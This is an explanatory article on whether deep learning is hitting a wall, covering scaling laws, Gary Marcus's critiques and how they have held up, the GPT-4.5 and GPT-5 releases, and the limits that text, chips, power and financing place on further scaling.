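# Is deep learning hitting a wall, and how would the onset of automated AI research show?

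## What do "hitting a wall" and "speeding up" mean?

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), from image recognition to chatbots. Engineers set up a large network of simple numerical units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit many examples. The method has improved in large part because developers kept giving it more data and computing power, and people disagree about how long that can go on. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Many people inside the AI laboratories instead expect progress to speed up as AI systems take over AI research.

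Part of this disagreement is about what the terms mean. "Wall" and "speeding up" each cover several claims, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on another. Telling the claims apart requires knowing how developers make language models and what formulas they use to predict the results.

### Training and using a language model

A large language model starts out as a text predictor. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the network's error, and it is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that came next. The training procedure changes the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to more text. Training compute is the total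 number of arithmetic operations in this process, and researchers usually estimate it as six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 operations.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pre-training. The model tries tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and the training procedure adjusts it according to its score. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies still spent so little on this stage that going from 100,000 dollars to 1 million brought huge gains. Companies were rushing to spend far more. A year later heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, said improvements increasingly came from "post-training", which covers everything developers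 do to a model after pre-training.

Inference compute is the computing power that a finished model uses to respond to a request. It matters more than it used to because RL has produced models that write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running sum. Without written-out reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in one go. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, managed over 100.

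### The scaling law

How much better does a model get with more training compute? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a long series of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss followed a power law. When neither model size nor text is in short supply,

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The next factor of ten takes 11% off what is left, so a hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving it would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million.

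Diminishing returns are thus part of the law, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line, which makes progress look effortless. But each equal step along the line takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so a steady trend needs exponentially growing inputs. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites for notable models, the loss falls by about 7% every year. If compute grew only by the same fixed amount each year, the yearly improvement would be down to half a percent after a decade, even though the law still held perfectly.

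The law must also break down at some point, because no model can predict text perfectly and so the loss cannot fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their own formulas begin to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and 9 × 10^23 operations, though they said these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected the 2020 paper's advice on how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. For a tenfold increase in compute, the 2020 paper advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on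 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It clearly beat Gopher, which used the same training compute but had 280 billion parameters and much less text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the disagreement to the 2020 paper's use of small models and its failure to count some of their parameters.

The Chinchilla paper also wrote the floor into the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit was faulty and redid it for the research institute Epoch AI:

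L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.82 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the penalties for finite model size and finite training data. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 0.16 could still be removed. Ten times the compute, divided equally between model size and data, would shrink that 0.16 by a third, but it would lower the total loss by less than 3%, from 1.97 to 1.92. The same improvement can therefore make scaling look like a success or a disappointment, depending on which percentage is used.

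### Why a lower loss is not the same as a more useful model

Customers don't pay for a lower loss itself. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about, and the relationship between the two can be very odd.

Take a task of many steps in which any single mistake is fatal. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps half the time, where

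H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an H of about 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has an H of about 693. The second model scores only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, yet it can finish jobs ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues make this argument and conclude that short tests may give an illusion of slowing progress.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves, and the paper's own experiments show the first assumption failing. Models with near-perfect accuracy on the first step became less accurate on later steps, partly because seeing their earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Qwen3-32B, the best model in one such test, answered without written-out reasoning and fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The formula therefore illustrates how a small gain can become a large one, but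 it gives no general rule for converting lower loss into usefulness, and on some tasks a lower loss may not help at all.

### Efficiency and effective compute

Developers also find better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute they need to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute.

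Amodei calls an improvement of this kind a compute multiplier. In his example, a company needs to spend $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks. With a multiplier of 2, the same result costs $5 million. He reports that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. Companies typically spend the savings on training better models, so more efficient methods have not reduced their spending.

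Effective compute combines the two sources of progress. If a laboratory trains its next model with 4 times the compute and methods that are 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. Under the 2020 law, the loss should then fall by about 12%, compared with 7% from the extra compute alone.

A multiplier shifts the curve without necessarily making it steeper, so the next tenfold increase in compute may improve performance no more than the last one did. This is unsettled, because Ho and colleagues also tested models in which better methods change the slope, and several fitted their data about as well as the model they preferred. A multiplier also need not be a fixed number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the amount of compute used, so a method that gives a factor of 3 in one training run may give a different factor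 in a larger one.

### Four meanings of "wall"

In the narrowest sense, deep learning hits a wall when **new models do worse than the scaling law predicted**. Diminishing returns alone do not count, because the scaling law already predicts them. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that returns "have always diminished, right from the start", and that developers had used the formulas describing this to plan their models.

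Such a shortfall is hard to establish. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026), a study from Meta, reports that the leading laboratories still forecast their large training runs almost entirely with power laws in compute. It also shows that the Chinchilla formula is inaccurate at the extremes. In one test, the formula missed the loss of the largest runs by 5.2% on average, while a formula with one extra parameter missed by 0.7%. On a second set of runs, the two missed by similar amounts, 2.5% and 2.3%. Since ten times the compute may change the loss by only a few percent, a slightly wrong formula can produce an apparent bend in the curve or hide a real one.

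**The gains may also cost too much.** The curve can stay straight while the next step along it stops being worth the money. This applies to inference compute as well. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a newsletter article, notes that on a chart OpenAI published for one of its reasoning models, cost rises exponentially for linear gains in performance. A system that outdid human experts but cost a billion dollars for a day's worth of tasks would be of little practical use. This wall moves with the price of compute and the value of the work. Sinha and colleagues suggest that if economic value follows the length of the tasks a model can complete, further scaling might well be worth the money.

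**Inputs can run out**, whether text, chips, electricity or capital. The scaling law describes what happens when model size and data grow together, and Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish if either is held fixed while the other grows. In Epoch AI's fit, a model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.89, however large it was. A data shortage would look like a bend in the curve on a plot of loss against compute alone, but the underlying law could still hold. The remedy would be more data or a better way of using it.

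The broadest claim is that **the approach can never reach a stated goal**, such as human-like understanding, however much it is scaled up. This comes closest to what Marcus meant. Restating his 2022 argument in Fortune (2025), he objected that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture what matters. Scaling charts plot those same measures, so they can't refute him. But the claim is testable only if the critic names the goal in advance, along with a result that would count as reaching it.

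### Three meanings of "speeding up"

Exponential growth is the baseline here. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the absolute gains grow each year, but the rate is constant, so progress is not speeding up. Speeding up means exceeding that rate, which can happen in three ways. The numbers in this table are invented. In each row, efficiency triples in the first year and improves sixfold in the second.

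| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 3× | 6× | 3× | 3× | 162× |
| Higher but steady rate | 3× | 6× | 6× | 6× | 648× |
| Rate that keeps rising | 3× | 6× | 12× | 24× | 5,184× |

The Chinchilla recipe was a one-time jump, because a laboratory could adopt it only once. Ho and colleagues calculate that it cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of the time. The rate of progress would be higher but steady if efficiency gains had risen from 1.68-fold a year, an estimate from 2020, to about 4-fold a year by 2025, as Amodei guesses, and then stayed there. People who talk about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems improve their successors, mean a rate that keeps rising.

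Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers did, could produce any of the three rows. It might yield a batch of overdue discoveries and then few more, or it might raise the pace of progress until another input, such as computing power for experiments, limits it. The rows are identical at the end of year 2, so one spectacular model or one very good year is not enough to tell which one is under way.

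The answer also depends on the measure. In the step-by-step example above, suppose accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%. On a test of single steps, each improvement is half the size of the last, and a critic will see a wall coming. But the length of task the same three models can complete doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138 to 277. Two of the best-known measures of AI progress can differ in a similar way. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into a single score, while the time horizon is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Progress that is steady on one may be accelerating on the other.

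## Who said deep learning was hitting a wall, and were they right?

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) appeared in the science magazine Nautilus more than eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. Marcus was arguing largely with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had said in 2020 that the method was "going to be able to do everything". Marcus made several claims in the essay, and some have proved more accurate than others.

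### What Marcus claimed in 2022

Marcus wrote that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever. He compared them to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that lasted for decades and then arguably slowed. He also suspected that AI was already close to its limits. He thought DeepMind's results with Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, showed that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

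Marcus also argued that scaling alone could not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a system that can do any mental work a person can, though there is no agreed test for it. Larger models had become better at predicting words, but he saw no reason why comprehension should follow.

Marcus's reason goes back to a 1998 experiment, which he described to Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for a computing magazine. He trained small neural networks to return whatever number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so none of the training examples had a 1 in the last place. A person would have noticed that the rule was to copy the input. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling gaps between examples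 they have seen (interpolation) and poor at going beyond them (extrapolation), and he thinks this is still true of today's far larger networks.

If Marcus is right, deep learning systems should keep making errors, especially in unusual situations, and much of his essay describes such errors. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. A Tesla failed to recognise a man holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. Marcus wrote that such mistakes hardly matter in an app that sorts holiday photos but do matter in radiology or driving.

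Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbols (codes that stand for things) and explicit rules for operating on them. Algebra and ordinary software both work this way. The rule x = y + 2, for example, gives the right x for any y, including values nobody has tried. Marcus pointed out that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and that symbolic programs do arithmetic more reliably and are easier to inspect and verify. He also cited a late 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries 3 to 1 at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, so memorising helps little.

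The response was mostly ridicule. Marcus (2025) recalled in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

### The second wave, in late 2024

In November 2024, people inside the industry began to voice doubts too. The investor Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential believer in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Three people also told Reuters that the large laboratories had met delays and disappointing results in trying to outdo GPT-4, which was then more than a year and a half old.

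The Information described one case, a model called Orion that OpenAI was developing. In May, Altman had told his staff he expected it to be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who had used Orion said it beat earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language tasks, possibly no better at programming, and might cost more to run. The employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. OpenAI had filled the gap partly with text written by other models, which made Orion resemble those models.

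Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, then told an audience that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and that some scepticism was healthy, which is close to what Marcus had written in 2022. Altman posted a single line, "there is no wall".

Everyone quoted here had money at stake. Sutskever had just founded a company with far less funding than its rivals, so he stood to gain if expensive scaling was over. Altman needed investors to believe that scaling was not over.

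The leaks are also weaker evidence than they seem for a wall in the narrow sense, where models do worse than the scaling law predicted. Testing for that requires knowing how much more training compute Orion received and what loss it reached, and OpenAI published neither. Employees instead compared Orion's improvement with the previous jump and with their boss's hopes. Their accounts are better evidence for two other kinds of wall, a shortage of inputs (good text) and gains that cost too much. Sutskever didn't predict an end to progress, and said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

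### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman introduced it as a giant, expensive model that would not crush benchmarks. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within five months. Many users liked GPT-4.5's writing, but smaller models with RL-trained reasoning could beat it at mathematics and programming, which made another very large pre-training run look like poor value.

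Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar experience that month with Grok 3, which Musk called the smartest AI on Earth and which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. When Marcus tried it, it made up a strong earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. These mistakes don't contradict the scaling law. Under the 2020 formula, 15 times the compute lowers the loss by about 13%, but the formula can't be used to predict which mistakes will disappear.

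Expectations for GPT-5 were higher still, because the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been so large. When it came out in August 2025, Altman compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert. Users quickly found elementary errors, and many missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

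However, GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, because the company was getting more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. The disappointment counts against OpenAI's promises and against the expectation that each new version number would bring as large an improvement as earlier ones had, but it is weak evidence about what a much larger training run would have produced.

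### How the claims stand in late 2026

In March 2024, Marcus reviewed about twenty statements from his own earlier essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, and rated nearly all of them "still true" or still open. He said he would have updated the examples and slightly softened the title, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them.

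The marking is generous. Several of the statements were descriptions of GPT-3 or complaints about hype, which later events could hardly refute. He also wrote that self-driving cars had seen no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. A more useful test is what each of his main claims ruled out.

Marcus was right that scaling laws are only regularities, but this ruled out very little. Kaplan and colleagues had already estimated where their formulas must break down. His riskier claim, that AI might already be running into scaling limits in March 2022, was wrong, at least about the date. OpenAI was showing GPT-4 to Bill Gates by that August, and Marcus accepts in a February 2025 post, *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, that GPT-4 was a huge advance. Some of his evidence was also weak. He cited DeepMind's Gopher, but DeepMind's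 own Chinchilla showed later in March 2022 that Gopher had far too little training text for its size.

The claim that scaling alone will not produce AGI uses "wall" in its broadest sense, to mean that an approach can never reach its goal. The claim has held up so far. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote that "the Game is Over" and that all that remained was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient. No laboratory works that way today. In early 2025 Stanford's language-processing group read OpenAI's published plans as a final admission that simply scaling up had stopped working, and Marcus quotes the group approvingly. But nobody has tested scaling to its limit. The laboratories turned to other methods because the next step in pre-training began to look expensive for what it offered. Nobody yet knows whether pre-training with a thousand times more compute and enough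 data would produce AGI.

Marcus was right that errors and invented facts would persist. Four years later, *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that one of the best models reads analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, although a Google system has won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that in work inside OpenAI and Google, AI manages much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

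Marcus did not say how often a system must err to count as "unreliable". His forecast would have come true whether systems got one in three answers wrong or one in ten thousand, though a company could build a business on a system with the lower error rate.

In 2014 Marcus proposed a test that could count against his view. In what he calls the comprehension challenge, an AI system should watch a film that was not in its training data and answer questions about it, such as why a character did something or why a line is funny. Marcus told Hoffmann that language models sometimes got this roughly right, though nowhere near as reliably as an average person. This gives a goal and a standard of comparison, but the test would be stronger with a fixed set of new films, a list of questions and a pass mark.

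### Do reasoning models refute Marcus or bear him out?

Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from models that reason in writing before they answer. Marcus counts these models as evidence for his view, while his critics see them as deep learning getting past the obstacle he said would stop it.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the clearest case because its developers published their method. During reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, a simple program scored R1's answers by checking the final result or running the code. That program consists of explicit rules, so in Marcus's view R1 combines neural networks with symbols, as he recommended. He adds that the need for any new technique confirms what he wrote about pure scaling.

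The rules in R1, however, apply only during training. The finished model is a neural network that produces one token after another, with no symbolic reasoning program inside it. If a rule that marks answers makes a system a hybrid, then so does almost any training with an answer key, and "hybrid" no longer distinguishes Marcus's proposal from what deep learning researchers were already doing. The reinforcement learning is also deep learning, because it adjusts the same kind of network in the same general way as pre-training. In 2022 Marcus expected deep learning to turn out to be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI, but it does not look like a tiny part of R1.

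Tool use is better evidence for Marcus. When a chatbot multiplies two large numbers by writing and running a short program, ordinary symbolic software does the arithmetic exactly. His 2022 essay recommended this division of labour. Still, the network learned from data both when to use a program and how to write one. Marcus also often cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which he considers a hybrid. Its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

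The argument is therefore partly about a definition. The essay did well in predicting that the best systems would mix neural networks with symbolic tools, but badly in predicting that deep learning would stall until researchers built symbols into it. Marcus later predicted that progress would need "new techniques besides pure LLMs" (large language models), which is a safer claim than either because almost any invention would confirm it.

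His more interesting objection is about where the new method works. Marcus expected gains in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically, and disappointment in most other work, where checking is hard. The early measurements do come from such easily checked fields. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that on three tests of science and mathematics, a model without reasoning would have needed ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size. That is a large difference, but the tests don't measure performance at giving legal advice or looking after a patient. Reports written from web sources can't be checked against an answer key either, yet by February 2025 Marcus was already conceding that he had not foreseen how well a system like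 Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing them, might work.

### How the optimists did

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the best-known failed prediction by a deep learning optimist. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", saying it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In March 2022, after the five years had passed, Marcus wrote that not a single radiologist had been replaced, and he repeated this two years later.

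Hinton's forecast combined two predictions, that software would get good at finding particular things in images and that it would then be able to do the whole job. The first came true. But Marcus noted that the systems of the time relied mostly or entirely on the image, took little account of the patient's written history, and could mistake dirt on an image for something real. Any benchmark that tests only the easiest part of a profession to score makes it easy to repeat the mistake of treating skill at that part as the ability to do the whole job.

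Other forecasts from believers in AI have a mixed record.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021: computers that think, read legal documents and give medical advice | A few years | People use chatbots for both kinds of work; how far to trust the answers is still in dispute |
| De Freitas, 2022: only scale and efficiency are left to work on | None | Wrong: laboratories needed new training methods |
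| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, 2024: Orion significantly better than the last flagship | Its release | Better, but by less than he expected |

Altman's 2021 forecast deserves some credit. Marcus quoted it in the essay as an example of hype and answered "maybe, but maybe not". In March 2024 Marcus still saw no reliable version of anything it predicted, but the forecast had not specified reliability. Much of the disagreement over who was right arises because optimists tend to claim success once a system can do a task at all, while critics wait until it can do it dependably.

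Marcus has been wrong too. In February 2025 he expected "a major correction, possibly soon" in AI investment, but spending has since risen steeply. He gave no date, though, so the forecast can't strictly be proven wrong.

### The critics' case at the end of 2026

The most broadly based statement of limits comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, organises. Every five years, a new panel of experts answers the same questions about the field. The 2026 panel had 12 members, with Michael Wooldridge of Oxford as chair, and its report came out in November. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling drove the chief advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and compute, which is shifting the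 frontier toward reasoning and inference compute.

Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, used a headline saying that scaling was "running out of road". The panel's wording is milder. It describes text as scarce and compute as costly, but expects better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to sustain progress. It concludes that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel also says AI is already transforming mathematics, software and the creative industries, which people once thought were out of its reach. AI's effect on the creative industries counts against Marcus's view that gains would stay in areas where a program can check the answer.

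The same Stanford institute also publishes the annual AI Index, whose 2026 edition states that AI capability is "accelerating, not plateauing", according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. The AI100 panel was describing the difficulty of one way of improving models, so both the panel and the Index can be right if developers have found other ways.

LeCun mocked Marcus in 2022, but he too considers language models the wrong path to human-level intelligence, and his objection is more fundamental. He argues that text contains only a small part of what a child or an animal learns by watching and acting. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed systems that plan using a learned "world model", which predicts the consequences of actions in an abstract form. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on this idea.

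He has also offered a mathematical argument that, like the earlier example, assumes any single mistake is fatal. If a model goes wrong at one token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on track only 37% of the time. But this figure is too low for reasoning models, which often notice a mistake and go back. His point about text is harder to dismiss. Models' trouble reading clocks fits it fairly well, though that one weakness doesn't settle whether more training on images and video would help.

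If LeCun is right, language models face a wall but deep learning does not, because his world models are neural networks too. He and Marcus agree about what won't work, but they disagree about almost everything that should come next. LeCun has never shared Marcus's enthusiasm for symbols. In 2015 he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio ended a well-known article in Nature with what Marcus took as a call to replace symbol manipulation outright.

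Ed Zitron, who writes about the technology business, is mainly concerned with money. In June, Zitron (2026) argued in *AI Is Slowing Down* that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that each gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion. He gets a total of $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but his inputs give $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. The real cost may be much smaller, because companies never build many of the data centres they plan.

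His figures for a single company are easier to judge. He calculated that Anthropic had committed to buying about $375 billion of computing and chips from five suppliers, and said it could pay only if its yearly revenue reached the $174 billion it projects for 2029. He also doubted that lenders would keep up, estimating that they were providing barely $250 billion a year for data centres and would have to provide $500 billion to $1 trillion.

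Lenders have lent more than Zitron expected, but they are charging more for it. AI-related borrowing in 2026 had passed $500 billion by December, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. That total may include kinds of debt that Zitron left out. Over three months, the extra return that investors demand for the risk of default rose by 5.6 percentage points for the data-centre company CoreWeave and by 1.8 for Oracle. The article also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI may spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecasts, while its expected revenue has risen to $35 billion.

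Zitron's worry is no longer unusual. The AI100 panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", as Constantin reports, and found no sign of its economic effects in national statistics or companies' returns. The newsletter Newcomer ran a quick poll at an AI industry summit in 2026 and found that 80% of respondents thought the industry was in a bubble, though almost all were optimistic about Anthropic's coming sale of shares.

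A financial collapse would not show that the technology had stopped improving, but it could cut off the growing supply of compute that the scaling trend depends on, and companies short of cash would probably cut research first. Only 27% of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paid use, according to Világgazdaság. The rest went on training, research, free users and other things, so slower development would help its profits. The company has already postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, giving safety as the reason. From outside, a pause to save money, a pause for safety and a technical wall could all look the same for a while, because each would delay the next model.

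## What limits scaling, and what has kept progress going?

Under the scaling law, steady gains require training compute to keep multiplying. That takes more chips, electricity and money every year, and more text for the models to learn from. All of these inputs have limits, but some limits are much closer than others.

### Training compute

The training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Most of the growth came from spending. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has lately grown about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these give a little over fivefold.

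Part of that money paid for longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake a developer whose run lasts for years. Compute growth could therefore slow after 2027, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Much of the improvement in those years must have come from something other than larger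 training runs.

### Text

Developers were already complaining of a shortage of good text when OpenAI was building Orion. An outright shortage may be about two years away. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimates that the largest pre-training runs will grow from 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. He thinks there is enough text for the 2026 models, but that the 2028 models would need 4.5 times more than exists and the 2031 models 15 times more.

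Developers can partly work around a shortage of training text. Nesov's rule is to split the shortfall between a larger model and repeated text. A developer with a 15-fold shortage would make the model about four times larger than would otherwise be best and train it on the same text about four times. He considers this plausible for up to four or five passes. Without a workaround, a 4.5-fold shortage increases the data penalty by about 73%, according to Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla formula.

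Some efficient designs worsen the shortage of training text. One example is the sparse model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token. Nesov estimates that using one parameter in thirty gives a compute multiplier of 6 over a model that uses all of them, but also needs six times as much text per active parameter. These are one person's estimates, and the laboratories keep the size of their text collections secret.

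### Chips and memory

Chips were the scarcest input in 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping supply. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023.

The top laboratories have increased their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the chip industry. Competition for chips has pushed up rental prices by about 30% this year.

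Memory is a growing part of the problem. It makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This is because the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again to produce each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it takes about 0.9 milliseconds to read them all once.

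The rack can serve hundreds of users with the same pass, which shares the work of that pass among them. But it must also read a separate record of each user's request, and the record grows with the length of the request. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the company's newest at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. Programming agents need long requests because they read large amounts of code.

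Capacity for this work was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so demand was roughly tripling relative to supply. The demand figure is rough because it mixes tokens from large and small models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, still less than half the estimated growth in demand. The shortage affects research too, because chips that are serving customers can't train the next model at the same time.

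### Electric power

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Power capacity about tripled each year, while computing capacity grew about fourfold each year because newer chips do more work per watt.

Power mostly limits how quickly developers can build, and where. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The largest known AI data centre, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's updates, reports that no site will be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Until larger sites open, a developer who wants a much larger training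 run may have to spread it over several places.

Anthropic has spread its wider expansion across several sites. Its partner Fluidstack is renting a total of 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at five sites from developers who control scarce power connections and permits. Building in parallel avoids waiting for one very large connection, so power looks like a cause of delay in 2026 but not yet a limit on scaling.

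### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI expected five large technology companies' investment to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre initially costs $38 billion, less than half Zitron's figure. Even so, if OpenAI's "low double-digit" means 12 gigawatts, the expansion would require about $380 billion in funding.

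So far, investors have been willing to lend money for AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined the $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was running at less than $9 billion. Investors have committed nearly $50 billion in loans, of which $34.5 billion pays for computing systems with Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, guarantees $30 billion of that $34.5 billion. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, and the unguaranteed part carries 8.5%.

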